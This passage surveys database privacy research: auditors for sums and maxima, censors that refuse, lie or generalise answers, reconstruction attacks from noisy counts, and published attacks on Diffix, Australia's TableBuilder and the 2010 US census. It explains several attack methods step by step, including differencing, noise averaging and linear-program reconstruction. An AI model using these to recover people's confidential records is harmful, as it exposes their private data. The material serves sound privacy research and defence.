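An auditor that prevents only exact compromise also fails to protect against close estimates. Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, presents a probabilistic definition of partial compromise to get around the known limitations of the older definition.

The definition starts with a prior, the probabilities that the questioner assigns to the possible values before he asks anything. It divides the range of values into intervals of equal width. After each answer, it compares the new probability that a person's value lies in an interval, called the posterior, with the prior probability. The answers are safe if, for every person and every interval,

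1 − λ ≤ posterior / prior ≤ 1/(1 − λ).

The administrator chooses a value of λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, a probability may fall to 0.8 times its original value or rise to 1.25 times that value. The lower limit matters because a questioner who can rule out an interval has also learned something.

For example, suppose each salary is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $40K, independently of the others, and the intervals are $10K wide. Each interval then has a prior probability of 0.25, and its posterior probability must stay between 0.2 and 0.3125. If two people earn $40K together, either could still earn anything from 0 to $40K with equal probability, so revealing their total leaves the probabilities unchanged. If they earn $44K together, neither can earn less than $4K, and the probability that a given one of them earns under $10K drops to 6/36, or about 0.17, which is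 below the 0.2 minimum. Their total is safe to reveal only if it lies between $37.5K and $42.5K, which happens about 12 percent of the time.

The auditor must decide whether to answer without using the true total, because a refusal based on that total would reveal that it is unsafe. It draws many random databases from the prior, keeping only those that fit the answers already given. For each sample, it computes the answer to the new question, adds that answer to the log and checks all the ratios. If too many samples are unsafe, it refuses. The questioner could run the same procedure, because it doesn't use the true records.

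The number of unsafe samples that can be tolerated depends on the risk the administrator accepts. If a questioner may ask 100 questions, and the chance that at least one answer breaks the limit should be at most 5 percent, it is enough to keep the chance for each answer below 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Estimating such a small chance reliably takes many thousands of samples for every question.

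Under the assumptions of the salary example, 88 percent of the samples for a two-person total are unsafe, so the auditor refuses. For a first question about 100 people, more than 10 percent are unsafe, so it refuses again. For 1,000 people, the figure is below one in a million, and the auditor answers. The total for a large group is rarely far enough from its expected value to reveal much about one member.

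Occasionally, the true database will be one of the rare unsafe ones, and the auditor will release an answer that breaks the limit. It can't refuse only in those cases, because a refusal would then reveal that the records are unusual. Its guarantee therefore bounds how often this happens, while the guarantee of the auditor for maxima has no exceptions.

Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that an auditor can apply this approach to sums. Generating the samples is the difficult part. With values between 0 and 1, the possible databases fill a cube with one dimension per person, and each answered sum restricts them to a flat slice of it. The auditor can sample approximately from the remaining databases by taking a long random walk among them. Nabar and colleagues later developed auditors for maxima, and for maxima and minima together, which handle partial as well as full disclosure.

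The assumption that the prior is known is more doubtful than the sampling. Salaries in a real college aren't uniformly distributed, and they depend on rank. A questioner who knows that Dodd is a professor starts with different odds from those the auditor uses, so an answer may shift his beliefs further than the auditor calculates.

A wrong prior can also break the guarantee for large groups. In the example, a total for 1,000 people is safe only if their average salary is within about $1.9K of the expected $20K. If they earn $28K on average, the true total changes the odds for each person by more than the limit. The auditor would release it anyway, because almost none of its samples have an average that high. Yet a researcher asks for an average because he doesn't know it. The definition works best for a questioner who already knows how salaries are distributed and wants to know how a particular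 group differs from that pattern, but most research has a different aim.

### A ceiling on one probability

A simpler policy limits the probability that the questioner may assign to a secret. In the earlier example from *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, with 20 equally likely ages from 21 to 40, the system leaked information because it rejected the question "under 25?" only for people who were under 25. The paper's solution is to check the limit for every possible age, so the system rejects the question for everybody.

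*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) applies the same idea to databases. Its mechanism checks each answer to a yes/no question that has a nonzero probability given the history, and authorises the question only if the secret's probability would stay below its limit under every such answer.

The age example also shows how soon such a system runs out of informative answers. At a ceiling of 0.15, at least seven equally likely ages must remain, since 1/7 is about 0.143 and 1/6 is about 0.167. The system can answer "under 28?" because that leaves either seven or thirteen ages. Neither group can be split into two sets of at least seven, so after this one answer the system must reject every further yes/no question that would narrow the person's age.

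### Lying instead of refusing

Refusals are conspicuous, so some researchers have asked whether a system should give false answers instead. In their field, controlled query evaluation, a policy lists the secrets and a component called a censor checks every answer against it. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov, 2015) describes a censor that distorts any answer that might violate the policy. In 1983, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied how to answer questions without revealing secrets, and Biskup and Bonatti later compared lying with refusing and examined how to combine them.

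Suppose the college's secrets are "Dodd is ill" and "Irons is ill", and that Dodd is ill and Irons is healthy. A censor that only refuses can follow the simulatable pattern by refusing a yes/no question if either answer, together with the log, would establish a secret. It therefore refuses to say whether Dodd is ill, and would do the same if she were healthy.

A censor that lies would answer that Dodd is healthy. A questioner who knows the rule learns nothing from this, because he would have received the same reply in either case. But earlier answers can leave the censor with no safe reply. Suppose the questioner first asks whether at least one of the two women is ill. The censor answers "yes", which is true and seems harmless because it doesn't reveal which one. If he then asks whether Dodd is ill, "yes" would reveal her illness, while "no", combined with the previous answer, would lead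 him to conclude that Irons is ill.

To avoid this, a censor that may not refuse must deny from the start that either woman is ill, treating the statement "at least one of the secrets is true" as a secret too. A censor that may both lie and refuse is less restricted. It lies when only the true answer would be harmful, and refuses when the lie would be harmful too.

| Question, in this order | Refusing only | Lying only | Lying and refusing |
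|---|---|---|---|
| Is at least one of Dodd and Irons ill? | Yes | No (false) | Yes |
| Is Dodd ill? | Refusal | No (false) | Refusal |
| Is Irons ill? | Refusal | No | Refusal |

If the questioner begins with Dodd, the censor in the last column answers "no" to all three questions. It tells him that Dodd is healthy and then has to deny that either woman is ill, since a "yes" would reveal that Irons is ill. The answers a user gets from such a system depend on the order of his questions.

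The combined method is safe even against someone who knows the policy and the rule. Its reply depends on the records only when both possible answers are harmless. Some database in which Dodd is healthy is consistent with every answer the censor has given, because the log never establishes that she is ill. The censor would have given the same answers and refusals for that database, so the questioner can't rule it out.

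Lying is still a poor choice for a statistical database. If all twelve employees' diagnoses are secret, the censor that only lies has to deny that anybody in the college is ill, even to a health officer checking for an outbreak. An honest user can at least see from a refusal that something is missing, whereas he would unknowingly include a lie in his results.

A lie about one person can also mislead someone about another. If a colleague knows that one of the two women is ill and believes the censor's false statement that Dodd is healthy, he will wrongly conclude that Irons is ill. The censor can prevent this only if its log includes what the colleague already knows.

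### Which fact should the system withhold?

Sometimes two facts are harmless separately but reveal a secret together. Suppose Dodd was on leave in March and the college paid for a clinic stay in her name that month. The policy allows the system to disclose either fact, but not both. One censor could withhold the leave and another the clinic stay. Each censor discloses as much as the policy permits, and the policy has no rule for choosing between them.

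*Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* takes up this problem for databases that combine records with general rules about the world.

A censor is optimal if it could not disclose anything more without breaking the policy. The 2024 paper considers all the optimal censors at once to avoid an arbitrary choice among them.

Refusals can still reveal information when a system confirms only what every optimal censor would confirm. Such a system confirms neither the leave nor the clinic stay, because for each fact some optimal censor withholds it. But every optimal censor would confirm that at least one of them is true, so the system answers "yes" when asked about "leave or clinic stay". The questioner can then conclude that both are true, because if only one were, the policy would have let the system confirm it.

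Under a stricter rule, the system answers every question using only the facts that all the optimal censors disclose. It then doesn't confirm "leave or clinic stay" either, and its replies match those for a database in which neither event happened. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* proves that this rule preserves confidentiality even when questions join conditions with OR. The system withholds two facts, although the policy required it to withhold only one.

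Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov also study censors that work from a view, a prepared version of the data without the secrets. The censor answers every question truthfully according to the view, so users cannot access anything the view leaves out. The administrator has to decide in advance what to leave out, but users then get the same replies regardless of the order of their questions.

### Giving a vaguer answer

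A censor can also tell the truth less precisely. *Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows* (2017) describes one that tracks the situations an observer still considers possible. Before releasing a value, it checks whether a secret would be true in every situation that remained. If so, it replaces the value with a more general one, and it then updates its record of what the observer knows. The proof that this preserves confidentiality assumes that the policy protects nothing the observer knew at the start.

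In the college, Cook and Knapp earn $50K together, and an exact answer about the higher salary would reveal that they both earn $25K. The censor could reply that the higher salary is at least $25K but below $30K. If it gave this reply only when the true figure was $25K, the reply would reveal as much as a refusal. So it has to give the same reply for every figure in that range, including $28K, which it could safely have disclosed. The questioner learns only that each of the two earns between $20K and $30K.

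## What happens if every answer is made slightly wrong?

A system that gives exact answers must refuse some questions. A system can avoid this by making every answer slightly wrong, and small errors stop the simplest attack. Suppose the college reports how many members of a group are ill, and each count may be off by 1. To learn whether Dodd is ill, a questioner subtracts the count without her from the count with her. The true difference is 0 or 1, but the errors can shift it by as much as 2.

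Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, asked how large the errors must be to stop other attacks too. In their model, each of n people has a secret bit, such as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The questioner can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a 1. The system may report any number within E of the true count, so the model covers random noise, rounding and deliberately chosen errors, as long as none exceeds E. The questioner knows E and who is in each group. He carries out a reconstruction attack, trying to recover most of the secret bits from many approximate answers.

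### If the system answers about every group

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof of Dinur and Nissim's first result. Suppose the system answers a query about each of the 2ⁿ possible groups, and each answer is off by at most E. The questioner looks for a list of n bits that fits every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Any list that fits differs from the true one in at most 4E places.

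To see why, take the ill people whom his list marks as healthy. The true count of ill people in this group is its full size, while his list gives 0. He has asked about every possible group, including this one, so he doesn't need to know which questions rule out the worse lists. The system's answer for this group is within E of both numbers, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, his list marks at most 2E healthy people as ill.

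In a hospital with 1,000 patients, errors of up to 50 would therefore leave him wrong about at most 200 patients. The proof also works for numerical secrets. Suppose the college rounds every salary total to the nearest $5K, so no answer is off by more than $2.5K. Anyone who has the rounded totals for all 4,096 groups can estimate the twelve salaries with a total error of at most $10K, or less than $1K per person on average.

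More than one list may still fit the answers. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that the theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. If two lists differ in 4E places, half in each direction, the system can give answers halfway between them, and both lists will fit. But if E is small compared with n, either list gives the questioner nearly everybody's diagnosis.

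This first result rules out the "noisy table" that many statisticians had hoped for, a distorted copy of the data from which researchers could compute accurate answers to questions that nobody had specified in advance. *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) reports frequent requests for such a table. Because the table would answer every question at once, an attacker could use it to reconstruct the records.

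The method is impractical, though, as an attack on a system that takes questions one at a time, because a hospital with 1,000 patients has about 10³⁰¹ possible groups of patients.

### An attack with fewer questions

Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs far fewer questions but more accurate answers. The questioner forms each group by tossing a coin for every patient to decide whether to include them. He then looks for n values between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers to within E, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. Dinur and Nissim used on the order of n log² n questions, and later work reduced this to a constant multiple of n.

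He allows fractions because finding a list of only 0s and 1s that fits a set of counts can be as hard as the problems that make exact auditing infeasible for yes/no fields. Fractions turn the task into a linear program, a set of linear conditions that standard software can solve in polynomial time.

A calculation shows why random groups are enough. Suppose a false list is wrong about 900 of a hospital's 10,000 patients. A random group contains about half of those 900, and the list's count for the group typically differs from the true count by around 15 or more. If the system's errors are at most 5, the list can fit an answer only if its count is within 10 of the true one, which happens about half the time at most. The chance that it fits all 20,000 answers is about one in 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so the answers almost certainly rule out every list with 900 or more mistakes.

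The typical gap between the counts grows with the square root of the number of mistakes. Errors of up to E can therefore hide on the order of E² mistakes, which is a small share of n if E is well below √n. The calculation covers only lists of 0s and 1s, but Dinur and Nissim proved a similar result for fractional values.

### Choosing the groups in advance

Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, replaced the random groups with a fixed pattern, which makes the attack faster and the proof simpler. In the pattern, each row gives every patient a plus or a minus. For each row the questioner takes the number of ill patients marked plus and subtracts the number marked minus. Here is the pattern for four patients, of whom A and D are ill:

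| Row | A | B | C | D | True result | Result from the system's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | + | − | + | − | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | + | + | − | − | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | 2 | 1.5 |

To estimate a patient's bit, he multiplies each result by the patient's sign in that row, adds up the products and divides by four. For B this is (2.8 − 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.5)/4 = 0.35. The estimates for A, C and D are 1.4, 0.3 and 0.75. Rounding gives 1, 0, 0, 1 for A to D, which is correct. The method works because any two patients have the same sign in half the rows and opposite signs in the other half, so the other patients' bits cancel out.

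The pattern limits the total effect of the errors. The squared errors of the n estimates add up to the average squared error of the results. Each result combines two counts, each off by at most E, so it is off by at most 2E. The squared errors of the estimates therefore add up to at most 4E². An estimate rounds to the wrong bit only if it is off by at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to that sum, so the questioner is wrong about at most 16E² patients.

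With errors of up to 5, the attacker is wrong about at most 400 patients, however many the hospital has. He recovers at least 96 percent of the diagnoses if it has 10,000 patients, and at least 99.996 percent if it has 10 million.

*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, sets out this version of the proof, which takes two questions per row. Dwork and Yekhanin need only n questions, because the questioner can get the second count in each row by subtracting the first from the overall total. The computation takes on the order of n log n steps, compared with a worst case of about n⁵ log⁴ n for the original linear program.

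### Why the square root of n is the threshold

A simple scheme prevents this kind of reconstruction if the errors may be somewhat larger than √n. Suppose half of a hospital's 10,000 patients are ill. The hospital keeps each record with probability one half, deletes the others, and doubles every count to make up for the loss. A random group contains about 2,500 ill patients, and the doubled count is typically off by about 50. Over 20,000 questions, the largest error would probably be around 200, or twice √n.

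The answers contain no information about the deleted patients, so a questioner can only guess their diagnoses and can expect to get at most about three quarters of all the patients right. So no attack can recover nearly everybody from every set of answers with errors of that size. Asking more questions lets reconstruction succeed despite slightly larger errors. Dwork, Smith and colleagues show that with m random questions, reconstruction works with errors of up to a small multiple of √(n log(m/n)).

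If the hospital deletes half its records, however, every patient in the other half is still exposed. As *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* stresses, preventing reconstruction is not the same as preserving privacy.

Random noise can protect everybody if it is large enough. Suppose a questioner knows every diagnosis in the hospital except one woman's, which is recorded as 1 or 0. He asks for the number of cases in each of 20,000 random groups, about 10,000 of which include her. Subtracting the cases he knows about leaves him with 10,000 noisy readings of her diagnosis, which he can average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the average is off by about 0.1 and reveals her diagnosis. With a standard deviation of 100, the average is off by about 1, and he guesses right 69 percent of the time. At 400, he guesses right 55 percent of the time, which is little better than tossing a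 coin.

The noise therefore has to grow with the square root of the number of answers. Differential privacy makes this calculation precise. It guarantees that one person's record can change the probability of any output only by a limited factor. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, differential privacy in some cases needs errors only slightly larger than those that still permit reconstruction. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (2026) studies what an attacker can still recover when a fixed budget ties the noise to the number of releases.

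The error matters more to a researcher when the group is small. An error of 100 is tolerable in a count of 2,500 cases but makes a count of 60 useless.

### A test on a hundred people

OpenDP's *Reconstruction*, a tutorial from an open-source project for privacy software, shows the effect of different errors using census records of 100 people. The attacker knows thirteen facts about each person, such as age and education, and wants to learn who is a US citizen. He asks how many citizens there are in each of 200 groups, using a formula that selects people for each group almost at random based on the known facts. He then uses least squares, a simpler method than linear programming, to find the values that best fit the answers.

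| What the system does to the answers | Share of people classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 | 95% |
| Computes them from a random sample of ten people | 62% |
| Rounds them to the nearest 20 | 55% |
| Rounds them to the nearest 40 | 73% |

Sixty of the 100 people are not citizens, so guessing "not a citizen" for everyone would score 60 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. Noise of 2 is well below √100 = 10 and gives little protection. In further runs with noise above 10, the attack did worse than guessing.

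With rounding, a larger error isn't always safer. The true counts average about 20, so rounding to the nearest 20 turns nearly all of them into 20, and the attacker learns almost nothing. Rounding to the nearest 40 gives 0 for about half the groups and 40 for the others, so he learns whether each count is above or below 20.

Larger noise also fails if the attacker can ask more questions. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, simulated a system that adds fresh, normally distributed noise to every count. For 100 people and noise with a standard deviation of 4, the attack's average accuracy passed 95 percent at 1,150 questions and 99 percent at 2,050. With 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99 percent only when the standard deviation reached 5, and below 95 percent when it reached 7. Solving each linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop.

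The original linear program requires the attacker to assume a limit on the errors, but normal noise has no maximum. If the assumed limit is too low, no list fits. In Cohen and Nissim's simulations with noise of 4, half the runs at 1,850 questions had no solution when the limit was 2.5 standard deviations. The linear program behind their main results assumes no limit. It chooses the values that minimize the sum of the gaps between computed and reported counts.

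### Some answers wildly wrong

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar had analysed this method to find out whether a system could protect its records by answering most questions well and the others with nonsense. In their version, the questioner gives every patient a random weight, drawn from a normal distribution, and asks for the total weight of the ill patients. He repeats this with new weights, and the number of questions is proportional to n. If fewer than about 23.9 percent of the answers are nonsense and the rest are exact, he almost certainly recovers every bit. If the other answers are instead off by up to E, he gets at most a constant times E² bits wrong.

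The 23.9 percent figure comes from the shape of the normal distribution. The gap between a false list's total and the true total follows a normal distribution across questions. Accurate answers count against the false list in proportion to the size of these gaps, and nonsense answers can count equally strongly in its favour. The system therefore helps the false list most by corrupting the answers to the questions with the largest gaps. In a normal distribution, the largest 23.9 percent of absolute values make up half of the sum of all the absolute values, so a system that corrupts a smaller share of answers cannot make the false list look better than the true one. If it corrupts a larger share, it can make the linear program return any chosen list.

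A slower attack, which searches through all possible lists, succeeds as long as slightly more than half the answers are accurate. No attack can succeed with fewer accurate answers than that. Dwork and Yekhanin describe a system that answers half the questions from the true records and half from a copy with every bit reversed, so a questioner can't tell which set of answers is true.

To corrupt the right answers, the system must choose its errors based on the questions and records. Independent random errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative protect much less. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar show that with such errors, almost every answer must have an error on the order of √n.

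Dwork and Yekhanin also found an attack that targets one chosen person and takes the same number of questions whatever the size of the database. The questioner asks for sums in which each patient has a whole-number weight below some prime p. He picks the weights so that the true answers, ignoring multiples of p, lie on a parabola whose starting point reveals the target's bit. He can identify the parabola even if almost half the answers are nonsense. If at least 60 percent of the answers to all such questions are within 1 of the truth, p = 2,003 is large enough, and about 2,000 questions give the right bit with a probability of at least 75 percent. He can repeat the attack to become more certain.

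The drawback is that the accurate answers must have very small errors, below the largest weight. Dwork and Yekhanin call this the weakest aspect of their result. A system that refuses weighted questions would also block this form of the attack, but it would still be open to attacks that use plain counts.

### Which groups the questioner can form

The attacks that use plain counts need a large variety of groups, and most databases don't let a user select patients at random. A user can often get the same effect by choosing patients based on facts he knows, as in OpenDP's example. Ordinary tables can also be enough for reconstruction. Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe results for tables that each combine the secret with k public attributes. The number of public attributes needed grows only as the kth root of n, the number of people in the database. For k = 3, reconstruction in a database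 with a thousand times as many people takes only about ten times as many attributes.

Reconstruction works if any two lists that differ in many places give clearly different answers to at least one permitted question. If the counts for two such lists never differ by more than 2E, the system can give answers that fit both. For example, if everyone has a partner of the kind the partner test looks for, swapping the diagnoses within every pair produces a list that is wrong for every person but fits even exact counts.

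Some useful families of questions are therefore much safer to answer than questions about arbitrary groups. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* mentions histograms, which put each person into exactly one category, and counts of people above or below thresholds. A system can answer these safely with errors much smaller than √n.

Researchers have since extended the theory to other kinds of secret. Asking for a count over a secret list of bits is essentially the same as asking in how many places that list differs from another. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (2025) generalises this to locating any hidden point from approximate distances. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026) considers a hidden point with real-valued coordinates. It leaves open how precisely a questioner can locate the point if he must choose all his questions in advance, or if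 some answers exceed the promised error.

### No single answer is to blame

Suppose the hospital's auditor judges each answer separately as it comes, and the questioner initially believes each patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. An exact count for a random group of 5,000 changes each member's probability of illness to the group's share of cases, which is usually between 49 and 51 percent. If the auditor lets probabilities rise or fall by a fifth, it permits anything from 40 to 60 percent. Each of the 20,000 answers would almost certainly pass, yet together they reveal nearly everybody's diagnosis.

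No one can identify the harmful answer afterwards, either. The questioner can choose all the random groups in advance and ask about them in any order, so any of the questions could have come last. If the system had withheld any one of the 20,000 answers, he would have recovered almost as much from the rest.

Dwork and Yekhanin write that the earlier attacks have "an all-or-nothing flavor" because the questioner asks a number of questions proportional to n before he learns anything, and then recovers a constant fraction of the bits. This description of those attacks doesn't prove that the early answers are harmless, since some methods recover part of the data sooner.

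An auditor that keeps a log can notice that the combination of answers is becoming dangerous, but it must then refuse or give less accurate answers. Reconstruction works against any system that answers enough of these questions with errors well below √n, however it decides what to release. Occasional refusals don't help much, because the questioner can fill in an arbitrary number for each refused answer and treat it as a wrong answer. For questions with random weights, an auditor that refuses fewer than 23.9 percent of them and answers the rest accurately is as vulnerable to reconstruction as one that never refuses.

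*AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the result to a different kind of audit. A statistical office wants to publish artificial records in place of a confidential file and keeps a protected sample of real records to test whether the artificial ones are good enough. Each test reports an average score over the sample. Someone who knows which people are in the sample and can choose what the tests measure can use the scores as answers about the hidden labels.

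Opoku and Banahene simulated this with 400 records, each with a yes/no label. An attacker using least squares recovered an average of 64 percent of the labels after 40 tests and 84 percent after 200. He recovered every label in half the runs after 360 tests and in all runs after 400. A linear program that used the known range of the labels recovered every label in all runs after 240 tests.

Audit Expert would almost certainly release all 240 scores, because there is practically no chance that any combination of them isolates one person. But the scores together determine every label, because each label can only be yes or no.

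Rounding the scores helped only when it removed a lot of precision. Rounding the averages to steps of 0.3/√n, or 0.015 for 400 records, only raised the number of tests needed from about 0.6n to 0.7n. With steps of 1/√n, or 0.05, the attacker recovered every label in at most one run in twenty, even with 1.2n tests. A step of 0.05 in the average is a step of 20, or √400, in the total.

An attacker who recovers the labels can submit a model that has memorised them. The model would pass the test but be useless for anyone outside the sample. Opoku and Banahene conclude that the office should count and cap the tests, and retire each sample after answering about n/2 tests on it at full precision.

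## Have these attacks worked on systems in use?

Researchers have tried such attacks on a commercial query system, on the algorithm behind an Australian government website, and on the published tables of the 2010 US census. Reports about these attacks often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that an attacker recovered values from the records (reconstruction), that the attacker also connected a record to a particular person (identification), and that somebody suffered as a result, for example by losing a job (harm).

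### Diffix

Diffix, sold by the company Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a database and adds noise to every count. Analysts can ask unlimited questions, so they could soon average out fresh noise by repeating the same one. Diffix therefore uses "sticky" noise, which is the same each time a question is asked. *Diffix-Birch* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2018) describes two layers of noise for each condition in a question. Static noise depends only on the condition, such as "age = 34", and is meant to stop averaging. Dynamic noise also depends on which people the question covers, and is meant to stop differencing. Each layer has a standard deviation of 1, so a question with three conditions gets six layers and a total standard deviation of about 2.4. Diffix also suppresses counts below a threshold that varies around four.

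From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, each with a client number and a status from A to D. They assumed the attacker knew the client numbers and wanted to find the loans with status C.

Cohen and Nissim's linear-program attack relied on random groups, but describing such a group normally takes many conditions, and Diffix adds noise for each one. They avoided this by defining groups through arithmetic on the client number. For instance, one question included a client only if a certain digit of twice the client number, raised to the power 0.7, was divisible by 5. With 25 multipliers, 14 powers, five digit positions and two divisors, they could form 3,500 groups, each with a short description.

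They first attacked a range of client numbers that contained 73 loans. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, well below √73 (about 8.5), and the attack recovered all 73 statuses. In three more ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 loans, the original runs got 100, 95 and 75 percent of the statuses right. They then found that some questions in the last range needed more numerical precision than Diffix seemed to support. Without those questions, accuracy in that range rose to 100 percent. They later reanalysed the answers with a linear program that set no limit on the size of an error, and it recovered every status in all four ranges.

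The attack reconstructed real data through a production system, although Aircloak ran the system in a test environment and had given the contestants full copies of the data. To identify a person, the attacker would still need to know whose client number it was. The contest provides no evidence that any borrower was harmed.

Aircloak reported in August 2018 that only two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both weaknesses. Cohen and Nissim had not examined the changes when they wrote. Asghar and Kaafar (2019) wrote in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* that the new version seemed to stop the reconstruction by restricting questions that would isolate individuals.

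*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) reports a different weakness, in which the noise itself can reveal who is in a group. Suppose an attacker knows five facts that together fit only one man in the database, and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people without HIV match four of the facts, then asks again, excluding anyone who matches the fifth.

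If the man has HIV, he isn't in the first group, so both questions cover the same people. Most of the noise is identical and cancels out, and the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If he doesn't have HIV, the extra condition removes him from the group. All the dynamic noise changes, and the standard deviation of the difference rises to about 3.5. The attacker can form other pairs by leaving out a different fact each time, then judge whether he has HIV from how widely the differences vary. The flaw resembles that of an auditor whose refusals depend on the secret records.

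A second version of the attack adds dummy conditions, which leave the group unchanged but bring in new noise. On four real datasets, Gadotti and colleagues used it to infer a private attribute for at least 93 percent of users, with 93.3 to 97.1 percent accuracy and a median of 304 questions per user. An optimised version needed at most 32 questions per user and was 91.7 percent accurate, but it covered only 55.4 percent of users. A cap on questions would therefore have to be very low to help.

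This attack reveals a private fact about a known person, so it does more than recover anonymous records. But the attacker must already know several facts about that person. Gadotti and colleagues demonstrated the attack in an experiment and did not report that it had happened to Aircloak's customers.

### TableBuilder

The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets people build tables from census data with an online tool called TableBuilder. The tool adds a random whole number to each count, within fixed limits such as −2 and 2, and suppresses very small counts. Questions that cover exactly the same people get the same random number, so repeating or rewording a question doesn't help an attacker find the true count.

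That last rule allows a differencing attack, which Asghar and Kaafar report from earlier work. Suppose an attacker knows that 30 people fit a description and that 29 of them are married. He asks how many people are in the group, then how many of them are married. If the remaining person is married too, both questions cover the same 30 people and get the same answer. If the answers differ, she isn't married. The answers can still agree by chance when she isn't married, but this happens only 16 percent of the time if the noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2.

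Asghar and Kaafar's own attack needs no such knowledge. It averages out the noise by asking about different groups that add up to the same total. To find the population of a suburb, an attacker can divide its residents into two parts by age, ask for both counts and add them, then repeat this with other divisions. Nine age groups can be divided in two in 255 ways. Each part is a new set of people, so its count gets new noise, but the true total stays the same. With noise of up to 2, the error in each sum has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 200 sums reduces this to about 0.14, so rounding the average to the nearest whole number almost always gives the exact population.

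The attacker can also recover a suppressed count by finding the exact total for several large age groups with and without the small group, then subtracting.

Asghar and Kaafar tested this on an interface that used TableBuilder's algorithm and suppressed counts of four or fewer. Their artificial dataset had an attribute with 107 possible values. With 400 questions per value, about 43,000 in all, they recovered all 107 counts exactly, including six that the interface suppressed. With 100 questions per value, they recovered 104. They also tested the attack on a public extract of US census data from 1994. With noise of up to 5, asking 500 questions per value still exposed about 93 percent of the counts by age.

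Keeping the noise limit secret wouldn't have helped much. An attacker can compare the reported total for a group with the sum of the separate counts for men and women, repeat this for many groups, and infer the limit from the largest discrepancies. Asghar and Kaafar calculate that for a limit of 5, an attacker who asks 200 questions succeeds more than 95 percent of the time.

For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't run the attack on the Australian census itself. Their results show that an attacker can recover exact counts from the algorithm, which is a limited form of reconstruction. A count of 1 identifies somebody only if the attacker already knows a person who fits the description. The experiments didn't use any Australian's data, so they are not evidence that anyone was identified or harmed.

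The statistical bureau acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder. It told Asghar and Kaafar that it would cap the number of questions per user, give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data, and monitor usage logs. Asghar and Kaafar welcomed the tighter access but doubted that the caps and monitoring would work. Unless the noise grows with the number of questions, it is unclear how many questions are safe. In their test, as few as 100 per value removed most of the noise. An attacker can also mix the attack's questions with innocent ones, and many honest researchers also split a population by age.

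Diffix resists this form of averaging. The noise it adds for a condition such as the suburb stays the same however the attacker divides the ages, so that part of the error does not average out.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, so an attacker didn't have to submit any queries. Many of the statistics were for single census blocks, which have about 50 residents on average. Before compiling the tables, the Bureau swapped some households between locations. It treated the swapped file as confidential. It released individual records only for a sample of people and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents, but it published tables for blocks with a single resident.

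Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the census tables revealed the individual records behind them. All of them were Census Bureau employees or contractors at the time. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and tried to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For each area, a solver searched for a set of records that matched all the tables used.

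For example, one block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gives the person's race as White, another adds that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Together, the tables give a complete record that none of them contained alone.

In larger blocks, more than one set of records may fit the published tables. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that there are practically infinitely many reconstructions, each attaching different identities to the records. To address this, Abowd and colleagues calculated how much any two solutions could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, 70 percent of the blocks, home to 97 million people, have only one solution, which anyone can verify from the tables. Nationwide, no alternative solution could differ from theirs in more than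 20.1 percent of the records.

Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for those 97 million people, at least at this level of detail, but still partly holds for the rest. With ages grouped into bands, 91.9 percent of the reconstructed records matched the original census responses, but only 46.6 percent did with exact ages. The reconstruction claim is the best supported of the three here.

To identify people in the reconstructed records, Abowd and colleagues matched the records to commercial lists from around 2010 that gave people's names, addresses, sex and birth dates. Each match let them infer a named person's race and ethnicity. Of the 166 million matches, 68 million, or 41.2 percent, were correct when checked against the confidential responses.

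The critics focused on this figure. According to Abowd and colleagues, Ruggles and Van Riper argued in 2022 that the method was no better than guessing. A person who ignores the reconstruction and always guesses the most common race and ethnicity in the block would be right 45.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than the attack. Abowd and colleagues accept that the overall rates are comparable. They also accuse Ruggles and Van Riper of letting one record count as a match for several people, which inflates the match rate.

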